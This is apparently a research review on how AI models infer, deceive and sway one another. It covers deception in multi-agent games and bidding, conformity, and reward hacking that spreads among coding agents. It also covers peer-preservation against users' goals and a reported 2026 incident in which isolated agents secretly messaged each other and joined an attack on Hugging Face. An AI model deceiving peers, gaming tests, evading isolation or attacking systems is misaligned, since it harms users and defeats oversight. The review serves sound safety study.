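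When given the algorithm's rules, GPT-5.4 calculated the opponent's next move almost perfectly. When told what the opponent currently believed, it made the best choice 96% of the time, up from 67%. But when it had to infer the opponent's belief from previous rounds, its estimates were less accurate than answering "50%" every time. Asking it to report those beliefs before predicting the next move did not reliably improve its predictions. The samples were small, with only 54 decisions in the comparison that supplied beliefs. The model also could not ask questions, so this tests how well it infers beliefs from behaviour, not how well it chooses questions.

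*Playing Along* (Xiao, Patil and colleagues, 2026) describes a task in which one model, the attacker, tries to learn where in a company someone works, while another, the defender, tries to leave it confident of the wrong answer. Suppose Diana works in the support department of the operations division, and the attacker already knows the division. If the defender places her in a different division, the attacker will notice the lie. If it places her in logistics, another department within operations, the attacker may believe it. The defender doesn't know how much the attacker knows, so it has to find out through conversation without arousing suspicion.

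The researchers prompted the defenders to reason about the attacker's beliefs, but GPT-5.4 still fooled an attacker with prior knowledge only 27% of the time, and Google's Gemini 3 Pro 34%. Gemini correctly estimated the attacker's prior knowledge less than half the time. The weakness that o3 showed in 2025 therefore persisted in leading models in early 2026, at least in this setting. The models of late 2026 are stronger and may do better.

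Unlike in Moore and colleagues' experiments with people, success here was closely tied to how accurate the defender's picture of its target was, with an average correlation of 0.92 across six kinds of defender. The difference probably lies in the targets. People could accept a fluent argument that had nothing to do with what they knew, but this attacker compared each answer with its own information and lost trust when they disagreed. As with the rational bot, persuasion that ignored its beliefs was unlikely to work.

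A correlation alone could mean only that better models are better at both estimating what the attacker knows and fooling it, so the training results are more informative. Xiao and colleagues trained Qwen3-14B, a small open-weight model, with rewards only for correctly estimating what the attacker knew at the start. Its success rate at fooling the attacker rose from 13% to 41%. Rewarding it only for fooling the attacker raised the accuracy of its estimates from 13% to 35%. With both rewards, it fooled the attacker about 42% of the time, more often than Gemini 3 Pro did. The trained defenders had learned to ask diagnostic questions and to pick up clues from the attacker's own questions before committing to a lie.

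## How models deceive one another in games and bidding

Suppose a web developer tells a client that a job will take 14 days when it will take 21. This is deception if the developer knows the claim is false and wants the client to believe it. Keller and Eisenmann explain that the client's false belief is then a sub-goal in the developer's plan. Deceiving someone on purpose therefore requires understanding that other people can hold false beliefs, which is why psychologists link deception to theory of mind.

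Researchers cannot observe what a model intends, so they compare its statements with the facts in its prompt, its later actions, or a plan it wrote in private beforehand. A mismatch with a later action may only mean that the model's decision changed after it made the statement. A plan to say one thing and do another is better evidence of intent to deceive, although the plan is also generated text and may not reflect how the model decides.

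None of these measures shows that a model has worked out what its particular target believes. A model can learn to say "It wasn't me" from crime novels, and can try that lie on almost anyone without knowing what they believe. The experiments also differ in how strongly they push models towards deception. In some, the model plays a murderer and can hardly win without misleading people. In others, nobody asks it to deceive, though it may profit from doing so.

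### Murderers and impostors

In *Hoodwinked* (O'Gara, 2023), GPT models play a text game in which a group searches a house for a key while one player secretly tries to kill the rest. After each murder, the survivors discuss it and vote on whom to banish. When GPT-3 Curie played the innocent characters, those who had seen the murder voted for the killer 82% of the time without a discussion and 70% after one. The killer's denials may have made some witnesses doubt what they had seen, though the longer prompt could also have confused such a weak model. Witnesses played by GPT-3.5 always voted for the killer.

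Discussion still helped the innocent side, because witnesses could inform the others. Curie players banished the killer in 33% of games without discussion and 55% with it. Stronger models tended to be better killers, escaping banishment more often in 18 of 24 comparisons. However, GPT-3.5 did better than GPT-4 on most measures. The published examples of the killers' lies, such as claiming to have been in the bathroom the whole time, could have been told to any listener.

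In *Deception and Communication in Autonomous Multi-Agent Systems*, Milkowski and Weninger (2026) ran 1,100 games of a text version of Among Us in which Meta's Llama 3.2 controlled every player. Most players are crewmates with tasks to finish, and a minority are impostors who try to kill them without getting caught. At meetings, the players talk and then vote on whether to eject someone.

Google's Gemini classified the 34,882 usable statements. About 98% were directives, such as a suggestion to check a certain room next. Among the statements labelled as deceptive, 91.2% were equivocation, vague or noncommittal talk that misleads without being strictly false. Another 2.2% were falsehoods, and 0.7% concealed relevant facts. Gemini could not classify the rest. Its labels matched human labels on 86% of a sample of 50 statements. Crewmates, who have no murder to hide, also equivocated by this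 measure, so some of the equivocation is probably just vague talk.

Equivocation was more frequent in games with more ejections (a correlation of 0.56). The researchers think impostors become more evasive under suspicion. But every ejection requires a meeting, so these games also contain more talk of every kind. No form of deception predicted which side won. The study compares whole games, so it cannot show whether a particular evasive answer changed anyone's vote.

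Equivocation is a good tactic for a player who knows little about its audience, because a vague answer is safe whatever the listeners saw. A false alibi fails if one of them was in the room at the time. An impostor can also deceive without speaking, for instance by pretending to work on a task. *Lies We Can See* (2026) points out that earlier testbeds could not capture this kind of deception.

### Bidding for a contract

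An impostor in a game has to mislead others to play well, but a company bidding for work can be honest. In *Evolving Deception*, Ying, Dai and colleagues (2026) wrote 50 scenarios in which two models compete for a client's business. In one, the client wants an online shop within 14 days for at most $5,000. One bidder needs 21 days and at least $3,500, and the other needs 10 days and at least $6,500. Neither can meet both conditions, but the client, played by GPT-4o, sees only what the bidders say. GPT-4o also audits each bidder's claims against the facts.

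When the prompt did not mention deception, the six models made at least one false claim in 84 to 94% of one-off bids. When it allowed them to misrepresent themselves, they did so in 90 to 98% of bids, but their win rates hardly changed. Ying and colleagues suggest that the models treated telling more lies as being more persuasive, and that lying less works better. In live debates, for example, Kimi K2 won 80% of contracts against Qwen3-Max without permission to misrepresent itself and 66% with it.

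But Qwen received the same permission, and its share rose from 20% to 34%. Permission cannot raise both bidders' win rates when one of them must win, so this comparison does not show whether lying more helps a bidder win. To test that, the researchers would have to give permission to only one bidder.

They also let one bidder read the record and outcome after a session, write down what it could have done better, and revise its own instructions. The table shows the effect of one such revision when nobody had mentioned deception.

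| Model | Contracts won | Turns with a false claim | False claims per session |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 6% → 48% | 64% → 78% | 3.5 → 3.9 |
| Qwen3-Max | 8% → 44% | 52% → 68% | 3.6 → 3.7 |
| Grok 4 | 10% → 40% | 36% → 48% | 3.3 → 3.6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 4% → 36% | 54% → 70% | 3.1 → 3.5 |
| Kimi K2 | 2% → 32% | 44% → 56% | 3.5 → 3.8 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 4% → 20% | 40% → 60% | 3.0 → 3.4 |

The models won far more often but told only slightly more lies, so most of the gain probably came from better-chosen lies or better salesmanship. The size of the gain is hard to judge because the reported win rates before the revision were 12% or lower for both bidders, which is odd if the client always picks one of the two. Ying and colleagues call deception an "evolutionarily stable strategy", but one revision by one bidder cannot show what would happen if both kept adapting.

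Another experiment suggests that the bidders relied on generic tactics. The researchers tested instructions that a model had revised in one scenario in nine others. After revisions that encouraged deception, Gemini and Qwen won every new contract, while bidders with unrevised instructions won 11 to 22%. After revisions that encouraged honesty, Qwen won 67%. A bidder can do well in any of these scenarios by promising whatever the request asks for, because the client cannot check the promises and is prompted to consider whether each bidder promised to meet the requirements.

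The comparison with honesty is complicated because, for Gemini and Kimi, the auditor counted more than five false claims per session after encouragement to be honest, compared with about 3.7 after neutral revisions. The researchers interpret the higher number as rhetorical effort, but the measure counts falsehoods.

A client with some information of its own, like the attacker asking where Diana worked, would be harder to fool.

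### Threats that do not come true

In *Is Lying an Emergent Behaviour in LLMs?*, Bhandary, Carucci and colleagues (2026) compared what 20 agents said in a game with what they did. All the agents ran on OpenAI's gpt-5-mini. The agents build up industry and military forces, attack their neighbours and use up a shared biosphere. If the biosphere runs out, everyone loses. Each turn, an agent can tell its neighbours whom it will attack next, if anyone.

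Without permission to lie, 44% of these declarations did not match what the agent did on the next turn. With permission, 65% did not. The researchers distinguish three kinds of mismatch:

| Name | Declaration | Next turn |
|---|---|---|
| Bluff | Will attack a certain neighbour | Attacks nobody |
| Diversion | Will attack a certain neighbour | Attacks a different one |
| Backstab | Will not attack | Attacks somebody |

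Permission doubled the share of diversions from 17% to 34% and increased bluffs slightly. Backstabs remained rare, at 0.4 to 2% of declarations.

Many of the mismatches are probably changes of mind. An attack succeeds only if the attacker has the larger force, and agents see their neighbours' current forces before they act. If a threatened neighbour arms itself, calling off the attack is sensible, but the study counts this as a lie. It did not record what the agents privately planned when they made their declarations.

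In some games, agents also saw how truthful each neighbour had been so far. This information left the overall rate of lying about the same but made backstabs rarer, and the share of games in which the biosphere ran out fell from 13% to zero. Concern for reputation does not easily explain this pattern, because the information covered every kind of mismatch and such concern should have reduced bluffs and diversions too. The researchers did not test whether neighbours believed the declarations, or whether a diversion left its real victim less prepared, so it is unclear whether the lies worked by changing anyone's beliefs.

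### Planning to say one thing and do another

A model can break a promise without planning to deceive. Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise*, told nine models that they had publicly announced a certain choice in a game, then asked for their actual choice. The models broke these promises in 56.6% of scenarios. GPT-5.1 judged that most of the brief reasons they gave showed little or no awareness of breaking a promise. But the researchers had picked the announcements, so the experiment tests whether a model keeps a promise, not whether it tries to create a false belief.

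A companion study, *When Agents Lie* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), let the models choose their own announcements. In each of ten rounds, five agents wrote private plans, made public announcements and then chose what to do. In one game, they split a restaurant bill equally. An expensive dish gives 10 points of enjoyment and costs 8, while a cheap one gives 5 and costs 2. If all five order the cheap dish, each ends up with 5 − 2 = 3 points. A diner who switches to the expensive dish gets

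10 − (8 + 4 × 2)/5 = 6.8

points, and the others drop to 1.8. If everyone orders the expensive dish, each gets only 2.

GPT-5.2 agents broke 96.7% of their announcements in this game, and in more than 90% of these cases the private plan already described the mismatch between what the agent would say and do. The prompt partly encouraged this by asking for the two separately. The tactic gained the agents nothing against each other, since all five ordered the expensive dish and earned 2 points. How often each model broke its announcements varied by game. Claude Opus 4.6, for example, broke 62% in one game and none in another.

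Even a planned mismatch between what a model announces and what it does can be harmless. Five Llama 4 Maverick agents went against 98.4% of their announcements by announcing the expensive dish and then ordering the cheap one, and they averaged 2.99 points each.

Llama did much worse when grouped with other models. A single Llama agent among four Claude agents averaged 0.02 points per round, while the Claude agents averaged 2.62. These scores would result if the Claude agents always ordered the expensive dish and Llama ordered the cheap one about half the time. Shi and colleagues suggest that Llama, unlike the other models, treats announcements as commitments. But Llama agents also ordered the cheap dish after hearing each other announce the expensive one, so they may simply favour the cheap dish.

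Claude ordered the expensive dish with both Llama and GPT-5.2, but earned more from Llama because Llama responded differently. The gap between Claude and Llama appeared in the first round, before either could learn anything about the other, so Claude did not need to recognise Llama as an easy target.

### Keeping quiet about the death room

In *Four Bridges*, Casey, Simeone and colleagues (2026) also counted silence as deception. In their game, four agents choose between four rooms, three of which contain food. An agent alone in a food room gets 2 points, two agents who share one get 1 point each, and three or more get nothing. An agent who enters the fourth room, the death room, loses a point. One agent knows which room is the death room, and the others do not know that anyone does.

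The informed agent's prompt describes its knowledge as secret and tells it to maximise its score, but does not instruct it to deceive. The agent also has a reason to keep quiet, because if all four agents avoid the death room, at least two have to share.

Eight frontier models each played the informed agent in 49 games. The researchers classified the informed agent's behaviour as deceptive in 73% of games overall. The rate ranged from 6% for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra to 100% for Claude Fable 5, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.6. The two Claude models mostly proposed the death room to another agent, while Grok mostly stayed silent or went along with a plan that sent somebody there.

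The deception rate depends heavily on how deception is defined. Only one of the 392 games was classified as containing a false statement about a room's safety or the agent's own knowledge. In three more, the agent offered to take the death room and then went elsewhere. Counting only these categories would reduce the rate from 73% to about 1%, though knowingly steering someone into a harmful room also seems dishonest.

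Deception made little difference to the results. The informed agent had a food room to itself in 91% of games, and this varied little with how it behaved. At least one other agent entered the death room in 94% of games. This still happened in 81% of the games where the informed agent openly named the death room, partly because the others doubted the warning. But honesty can hurt the informed agent's results when the others believe it. In a separate test with Qwen3.6-27B, a version strongly steered towards honesty persuaded the others to stay out of the death room, but it got a food room to itself in only 27% of games, compared with 80% for the ordinary version.

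Telling the informed agent that the death room was permanently fatal substantially reduced deception only in Claude Opus 5, from 100% to 76%. Telling all four agents that one of them knew where the death room was sharply reduced deception in six of the eight models, including from 90% to zero in GPT-5.6 Sol and from 100% to 18% in Claude Opus 5. It stayed high in Claude Fable 5 and Grok 4.6. The number of games in the false-statement category rose from 1 to 42, and in 39 of these the informed agent denied having the information when another agent asked.

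This is the best evidence in these studies that models fit their deception to what their peers know. An agent can stay silent while nobody suspects there is anything to tell, but once the others suspect, it has to confess or lie. However, the models may only have been responding to direct questions, which Casey and colleagues think were a major cause of the change. Researchers could test this by telling only the informed agent that the others know someone is informed. The others would then have no reason to ask. If deception still fell, their questions could not be the whole explanation.

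## How models are swayed by other models

A peer can change what a model does without deceiving it. Suppose the cleanup agent plans to leave the coding agent's file where it is. A third agent might give it a good reason to move the file, or just sound very sure. Several agents might say they would move it. The cleanup agent might see in a log that others have moved similar files, or it might move the file as a favour to an agent that has been helpful in the past.

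Models can be swayed in most of these ways without considering what their peers believe. A model can assess an argument without considering who made it, and can copy an example from a log as it would from a manual. But how much a peer's confidence or agreement should count depends on what the peer knows.

### Arguments

Bozdag, Mehri and colleagues (2025), in *Persuade Me if You Can*, had models hold conversations in which one tries to make the other agree with a claim. The listener rates its agreement from 1 (completely oppose) to 5 (completely support) as the conversation goes on. If the rating rises from *s*<sub>0</sub> to *s*<sub>1</sub>, the persuader scores

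(*s*<sub>1</sub> − *s*<sub>0</sub>) / (5 − *s*<sub>0</sub>),

which is the share of the possible increase that it achieved. Moving a listener from 2 to 4 scores 2/3. If the rating falls, the formula divides by *s*<sub>0</sub> − 1 instead, so driving a listener from 2 to 1 scores −1.

The claims included 961 opinions, such as that shops should be allowed to sell lab-grown meat, and 817 false answers to factual questions. Llama-3.3-70B and GPT-4o were about equally persuasive, and both were much more persuasive than Claude 3 Haiku. Persuaders were about as effective with falsehoods as with opinions, but how easily a listener was persuaded depended on the type of claim. GPT-4o resisted false claims over 50% more strongly than Llama-3.3-70B did, but it was fairly easy to sway on opinions in longer conversations. Most of the change in listeners' positions came after the first two arguments.

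A listener's agreement rating can rise without the listener accepting the claim. On false claims, average agreement dropped when the researchers restated the claim and asked for a final opinion. Weaker persuaders had sometimes adopted the listener's view, so the listener was agreeing with the persuader and no longer with the claim. Still, when listeners had to choose between written answers, their choices matched their final ratings more than 90% of the time in most settings. Llama-3.1-8B's ratings are less reliable because it rated the same claims inconsistently even without a persuader.

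Opinions have no right answer, so these scores cannot show whether good arguments persuade models more easily than bad ones. *Persuasion Dynamics in LLMs* (2025) tested persuasion towards right and wrong answers separately, using difficult multiple-choice questions. GPT-4o answered 56% correctly at first. After three rounds of persuasion towards the right answer, it had corrected 85% of its mistakes, raising its accuracy to 94%. After three rounds towards a wrong answer, it had abandoned 51% of its correct answers, and its accuracy fell to 27%. GPT-4o was thus easier to correct than to mislead.

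*Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models* (2026), a study of models that decide legal cases, cites earlier work in which larger models and reasoning models were harder to persuade. Developers can also train models to resist misinformation while still accepting corrections. *Teaching Models to Balance Resisting and Accepting Persuasion* (2024) did this using dialogues between models as training data.

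### Majorities

Peers can also change a model's answer without giving reasons. In *Conformity in Large Language Models*, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues found that every model they tested conformed to the majority to some extent, whether or not its first answer was right.

*Easier to Mislead Than to Correct* (Qu, Fu and Hu, 2026) compared the two kinds of change in one experiment. A model answers a question, reads the answers of six simulated peers, and answers again. The peers only state their answers, with messages like "I go with (C)". In the split condition, three peers give the right answer and the other three each give a different wrong one. In the other conditions, all six give the right answer or all six give the same wrong one.

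| Model | Right answers lost (split → all peers wrong) | Wrong answers corrected (split → all peers right) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 4.1% → 95.5% | 55.6% → 98.2% |
| Mistral-7B | 51.7% → 61.3% | 24.4% → 39.9% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 10.5% → 18.4% | 3.2% → 5.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 17.8% → 79.6% | 44.0% → 59.0% |
| All four | 15.6% → 62.9% | 32.7% → 51.5% |

Qu and colleagues conclude that misleading a model is much easier than correcting it, since unanimous peers, compared with split ones, raised the rate of misleading by 47 points and the rate of correction by only 19. But the split groups are a biased baseline, because the right answer has more votes in them than any other. That protects correct answers and corrects some wrong ones. Unanimous groups misled models 62.9% of the time and corrected them 51.5% of the time, a much smaller gap. The researchers also note that the questions a model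 first gets wrong are probably harder. Qwen hardly fits the conclusion, because it followed a unanimous group almost every time, whether the group was right or wrong.

GPT-4o showed the opposite pattern when given arguments. It is a stronger model than these four, so the comparison is loose, but it may matter that the four saw only votes, without reasons. A bare vote is enough to lower a model's confidence in a correct answer, but it gives little help with a question the model could not solve.

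Unanimous peers also made mistakes more alike. When all six peers chose the same wrong answer, 56.8% of the initially wrong answers changed to it. When the peers were split, only 20.7% changed to any of the wrong answers offered.

To test whether it matters that peers commit to an answer, Qu and colleagues had some peers say they were unsure. Models changed 25.3% of their answers when all six peers were unsure and 34.9% when all six gave an answer, three right and three wrong. Models therefore did much of their revising without any peer suggesting an answer, after only hearing that others were unsure and being asked again. Earlier studies they review found that models yield more when their peers sound confident and when the models themselves are less confident.

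Asking models to reason step by step reduced the share of right answers they abandoned when the majority was wrong from 63.9% to 36.5%, but it also made them less likely to accept corrections. Asking them to reconsider at the end reduced that share to 41.2%, but the share of mistakes corrected by a unanimous right group also fell, from 52.7% to 33.4%. Hu's *One Axis, No Brake* explains why it is hard to block only the harmful changes. A change is harmful exactly when the first answer was right, so a model would already have to know which of its answers were right to identify the harmful changes.

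How much weight the peers' agreement deserves depends on how they reached their answers. Suppose two answers start out equally likely and each peer finds the right one 60% of the time. If six peers independently reach the same answer, its odds rise by a factor of (0.6/0.4)<sup>6</sup>, or about 11. If five of them copied the sixth, the odds rise by a factor of only 1.5. A model can tell these cases apart if it represents what its peers know, but not if it only counts votes. Qu and colleagues did not vary how the peers reached their answers, so their results don't show which kind of model they tested.

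### Blue agents and green agents

Models can be swayed more by wrong answers from peers in their own group than from peers in another group. *LLMs Trust Their Own* (Soffer, Shwartz-Ziv and Shani, 2026) tested 12 open-weight models with seven peers who all gave the same wrong answer. When groups weren't mentioned, models switched to that answer 13.3% of the time. The researchers then told a model that it belonged to "Group Blue" and labelled the peers blue or green. Models followed a wrong blue majority 16.4% of the time and a wrong green majority 4.2% of the time, although the colours meant nothing.

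Real differences between groups had weaker effects. Models followed wrong majorities 17.4% of the time when the peers were AI assistants and 11.8% when they were humans. The rate for humans was not reliably different from the rate without groups. Soffer and colleagues suggest that training models to defer to people may protect human opinions from being discounted, or that models already assume unlabelled participants are human.

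They also added a peer who gave the right answer. In Solomon Asch's 1950s psychology experiments, one such peer cut people's conformity from about 32% to 5.5%. The table shows how often models followed the wrong majority, averaged over three ways of forming groups (colours, AI or human, and model family).

| Wrong majority | No ally | Ally from the model's own group | Ally from the other group |
|---|---|---|---|
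| The model's own group | 16.7% | 16.4% | 21.4% |
| The other group | 7.6% | 5.2% | 8.3% |

An outsider who gave the right answer made models more likely to side with their own group's wrong one. That is hard to explain as an inference about what the peers know, since the extra answer should have made models more likely to answer correctly or, at worst, had no effect. Step-by-step reasoning halved the rate at which models conformed to an unlabelled majority, to 6.7%, and removed most of the differences between groups. The majorities in this study were always wrong, so it doesn't show whether models also ignore outsiders who agree on the right answer, though they probably do.

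### Two out of ten or twenty out of a hundred

The size of a majority can mean the number of peers who agree or their share of the group. Baumann and Starnini (2026), in *Predictability of Collective Behavior in Networks of LLM Agents*, separated these with Mistral 7B. They told it to act as a social media user who wants engagement, showed it a political post, and said how many of the accounts it follows had shared the post. They repeated each question 200 times to estimate

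*f*(*m*, *k*) = P(share | *m* of *k* contacts have shared).

Neither the proportion nor the number of contacts who had shared a post explains the model's behavior on its own. When 2 of 10 contacts had shared a post, the model shared it at most 1% of the time. When 20 of 100 had, it shared the post 20% to 94% of the time, depending on the post. With 20 contacts, sharing became more likely than not once 28% to 34% of them (about 6 or 7) had shared, and with 152 contacts, once 8% to 12% (about 12 to 18) had.

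The post's content influenced the model most when there was little social information. When one of three contacts had shared a post saying that everybody should have the right to own a gun, the model shared it 82% of the time. In the same situation, it shared each of the other three posts at most 23% of the time.

Baumann and Starnini then ran networks of 1,000 such agents. They could use the responses of single agents to predict how far a post would spread, but only if they accounted for the number of contacts. In networks where a few agents had very many contacts, between 6% and 15% of agents had to share a post at the start for it to reach half of all agents. The agents had no memory and did not exchange reasons. They were also instructed to seek engagement, so sharing a post is weak evidence that a model accepts its content.

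### A teammate's cheat

In many shared tasks, agents see one another's work but never discuss it. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, tested whether bad examples spread this way. Reward hacking means getting a passing grade by exploiting a flaw in the grading. Each agent received a programming problem in which one test expected a wrong value, so every correct program failed it. An agent could cheat by, for example, returning the wrong value for that test's input. The instructions forbade writing code aimed at particular tests and told agents to stop and explain if they could not complete the task.

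The 17 preregistered experiments covered six main models and 20,111 agents, although at least 80% of the agents ran on OpenAI's gpt-5.6-luna. When agents worked alone, 7% cheated. In teams, agents could open a record of their teammates' submissions, each labeled "accepted" if the code passed the visible tests and "rejected" if not. When the record contained an accepted cheat, 94% of agents cheated, compared with 4% when it contained only honest work.

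Those figures come from live teams, where agents would have seen more cheats on problems that invite cheating. Vaid therefore also planted cheats in the record:

| Model | No cheat in the record | One accepted cheat | Three accepted cheats |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-5.6-luna | 44% | 96% | 100% |
| gpt-4.1 | 9% | 86% | 94% |
| gpt-5.6-terra | 17% | 58% | 68% |

Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat. This may not hold for Claude models in general, since Claude Opus 4.7 copied cheats far more often than GPT-5.5 in *Reward hacking as a transmissible strategy in multi-agent coding systems* (2026), which Vaid cites.

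Rejecting a cheat only weakly deterred other agents from cheating. In one experiment, an AI reviewer read each submission and approved only 1 of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents who then saw these cheats in the record (34%) also cheated. In another experiment, 96% of agents cheated after seeing an accepted cheat. When a line was added saying that an audit had reversed the decision and penalised the cheater, 68% still cheated.

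Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents, in which each agent saw the unlabelled code of six neighbours. One planted agent cheated in every round. On the first of two problems, the share of the other agents who cheated rose from 11% to 30% over the next three rounds. Agents with at least one cheating neighbour cheated 44% of the time, compared with 2% for the rest. On the second problem, none of the 3,055 agents cheated despite the planted example, so the spread of cheating depends heavily on the task. If the 2% includes those agents, part of the gap between 44% and 2% comes from the difference between the problems.

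### Imitation or permission?

An agent that sees a teammate cheat may simply imitate it, or may infer that cheating is acceptable here. Vaid leans towards the second explanation, because changing only the label changed how often agents cheated, and agents often cited the acceptance when explaining their choice. Even without an example to copy, a single sentence saying that code which passes the visible tests is accepted seems to have increased cheating. With that sentence, 30 of 68 agents cheated, compared with 4 of 68 given an empty record and no such sentence.

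Vaid trained a probe on Llama-3.1-8B to detect the statement that cheating is permitted, and it gave weaker support. On a scale where working alone scores 0 and explicit permission scores 1, the accepted cheat scored 0.49 and the same cheat without labels scored 0.35, but the margins of error overlap a good deal.

The labels mix permission with usefulness. An agent that sees a trick labelled "accepted" can infer both that nobody objected and that the trick works. An audit that penalises the cheater shows disapproval, but it also makes the trick look less profitable. An agent whose honest attempts keep failing has reason to value a method that works. In another experiment, 14% of agents cheated after seeing six honest teammates fail, while none did after seeing an empty record.

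Other results are harder to explain by usefulness alone. A note admitting that the test was faulty cut cheating in gpt-4.1 from 86% to 44%, though the trick worked as well as before. With an unlabelled cheat in view, 54 of 84 agents cheated, but only 18 did when an honest agent had also posted a warning in the team chat that named the faulty test and the rule. The warning had much less effect when the record labelled the cheat as accepted, and 82% still cheated. A message from the cheater recommending the method had no effect. Agents seem to have learned the method from the example but relied on other cues to decide whether they were allowed to use it.

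The agents probably do infer what is acceptable, but more to whoever grades the work than to the teammate. An agent can learn that the system accepted a cheat without knowing what a teammate believed. The teammate may hardly matter, since all 84 agents cheated when the record presented an accepted cheat as a teammate's work, and 72 of 84 still did when it presented the same cheat as their own earlier attempt.

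The effect also persisted after the example was gone. Among agents that went on to a new problem with an empty record, 70% cheated if they had seen an accepted cheat before, compared with 32% if they had not. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the figures were 39% and 32%, so the effect carried over mostly through the conversation itself rather than the notes.

### Helping other agents

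A model's attitude towards a peer can also affect its behaviour. In *Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models* (2026), all eight models tested acted to protect other models, contrary to the goals users had set, and did so more for peers with whom they had cooperated well. A replication, *Peer Preservation in LLMs*, confirmed this effect of trust in five of these models, although the rates for some differed considerably from the original. It also found that four models protected a human colleague about as much as an AI one, which counts against the idea of a special loyalty among AIs. The models learned about the relationship from a record of past cooperation, which showed how the peer had behaved but not what it currently believed.

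In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing on security tasks seem to have been swayed by one another's attitudes, example and requests. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, describe how about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated found a way to exchange messages. About 700 of them went on to take part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Wijk and Cotra work at METR, which evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt works at the safety organisation Redwood Research.

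Many of the agents had tasks that were impossible to complete as instructed, and they were looking for another way to get a passing score. Over 90% of the 533 agents active on the message board during the main phase of the attack soon joined in. They recognised that the attack was out of bounds and unethical. According to the investigators, they joined because they thought it would help the group find ways to cheat, and because they were generally inclined to help their "peers".

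Some agents assigned work to others, which passed parts of it on. Some acted as recruiters and pressed other agents to risk failing their own tasks for the benefit of the group. Wijk and colleagues think agents may have interpreted such requests as instructions. One OpenAI researcher pointed out that the agents had learned in training to collaborate with other agents in certain cases. This could explain the behavior, but the investigators did not look into it.

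It is difficult to estimate how much the agents influenced one another. Nearly all of them ran on the same internal model, many faced the same obstacle, and most had found the message board while already trying to cheat. Similar agents in similar situations might have done similar things without any pressure. But agents that arrived once the attack was under way joined it very quickly, and some ruined their own chances for the sake of the others, which they would have had no reason to do alone. The investigators also relied on GPT-5.6 Sol to read most of the transcripts, and they warn that it tended to adopt the perspective of the agents in them. About 5% of those agents were running on GPT-5.6 Sol itself.

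*Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior* quotes an agent that, unlike some others, decided not to take part after working out what another agent was probably doing and judging it malicious.

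## What this means for the safety of systems with many models

The main worry about models that can model one another is that they will manipulate one another. As an argument, it has four premises:

1. A model can infer what a peer believes.
2. It can plan messages or actions that would change those beliefs.
3. It has a reason to mislead the peer.
4. The peer is susceptible.

A model that meets all four conditions in one interaction will probably manipulate its peer at least some of the time. *A Survey of Theory of Mind in Large Language Models* (Nguyen, 2025) describes how this could lead agents to exploit one another, escalate conflicts beyond human control, or secretly collude while people are supervising them.

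### How well the premises hold

Some models can infer a peer's beliefs well when the prompt contains the relevant facts. In the word game from Rocca and colleagues, Gemini 3.1 Pro nearly always allowed for a partner who did not know its profession, though most of the smaller models did not. Inferring beliefs from behaviour or through questions is harder. GPT-5.4 did this poorly in hide-and-seek, and o3 rarely persuaded Moore and colleagues' rational bot unless the prompt included what the bot knew and valued. In Slater and colleagues' planning tasks, GPT-5 created the required false beliefs 80% of the time, but the characters went wherever it sent them.

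A model's reasons to mislead depend a great deal on its situation. *DecepEval* (2026), a benchmark that draws on theories of why people commit fraud, varies the pressure, incentive, opportunity and conflict a model faces. Its 1,532 test cases come from 28 professional scenarios, and each has a neutral version and one with an added inducement. The inducements increased deception across nine frontier models, even among those that rarely deceived without one. When Shi and colleagues assigned promises to models in games with two options, the models broke them more than 70% of the time if they stood to gain from it.

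A company could accidentally give one agent a reason to mislead another. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2025), in *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems*, imagine a retailer with one agent that must keep products in stock and another that must avoid tying up cash in inventory. Nobody tells either agent to mislead the other, but when the cash agent delays orders, the stock agent marks every order as critical. The cash agent then requires approval for any order above $10,000, and the stock agent splits its large orders into purchases of $9,999.

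How susceptible agents are to a lying peer depends partly on what they can do about it. In *Multi-Level Analysis of Communication in Multi-Agent LLM Games*, Tirapongprasert, Das and Dube (2026) placed one agent instructed to deceive in a group with three others. All four ran on Gemma-3-12B, a small Google model. In each round, an agent could harvest apples for itself or do cleaning work, which earned it nothing but kept the shared supply from running down. The table shows average earnings per round.

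| The other three agents | Messages allowed? | Deceiver | Each of the others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Told not to exploit anyone | no | 3.76 | 2.14 |
| Told not to exploit anyone | yes | 7.13 | 1.38 |
| Told only to maximise their own earnings | no | 3.92 | 2.03 |
| Told only to maximise their own earnings | yes | 7.87 | 1.21 |

In the cleaning task, exchanging messages nearly doubled what the deceiver earned and left everyone else worse off. In a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma between two agents, the deceptive agent broke 84% of its promises to cooperate, but its partner could retaliate by defecting. In a calculation of which kinds of agent would spread if the more successful kinds became more common, the deceptive kind died out when agents could exchange messages. The cleaners could not retaliate against the deceiver alone, because an agent that stopped cleaning would also have hurt the other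 cleaners.

The support for the four premises comes from different models in different settings. The task in *Playing Along*, in which a model had to mislead a suspicious peer about where somebody worked, comes closest to testing all four together. Gemini 3 Pro succeeded about a third of the time, and a much smaller Qwen model did somewhat better after special training. Both models had been told to mislead, so the argument is fairly strong for models whose instructions or training call for deception. It is much less clear how often a model would plan around a peer's beliefs without such instructions or training.

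### Agents that know too little about one another

Reid and colleagues at the Gradient Institute, an Australian research organisation, analyse agents that a single organisation controls. They judge that most of the risk to organisations currently comes from agents that are not capable enough, rather than from skilled manipulators. One of the six kinds of failure they describe is "deficient theory of mind", in which agents make wrong assumptions about what their peers know, want or will do. Agents may then duplicate work, leave gaps that each expects another to fill, or get stuck because they do not realise whom to ask.

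In their example, a sales agent sees that old game consoles have become popular online and predicts that demand will quadruple. It tells an inventory agent and a pricing agent at the same time. The inventory agent orders a huge number of consoles, assuming the price will stay the same. The pricing agent raises the price by 250%, so demand collapses and the company is left with full warehouses. Both agents responded sensibly to the forecast, but neither considered how the other would respond.

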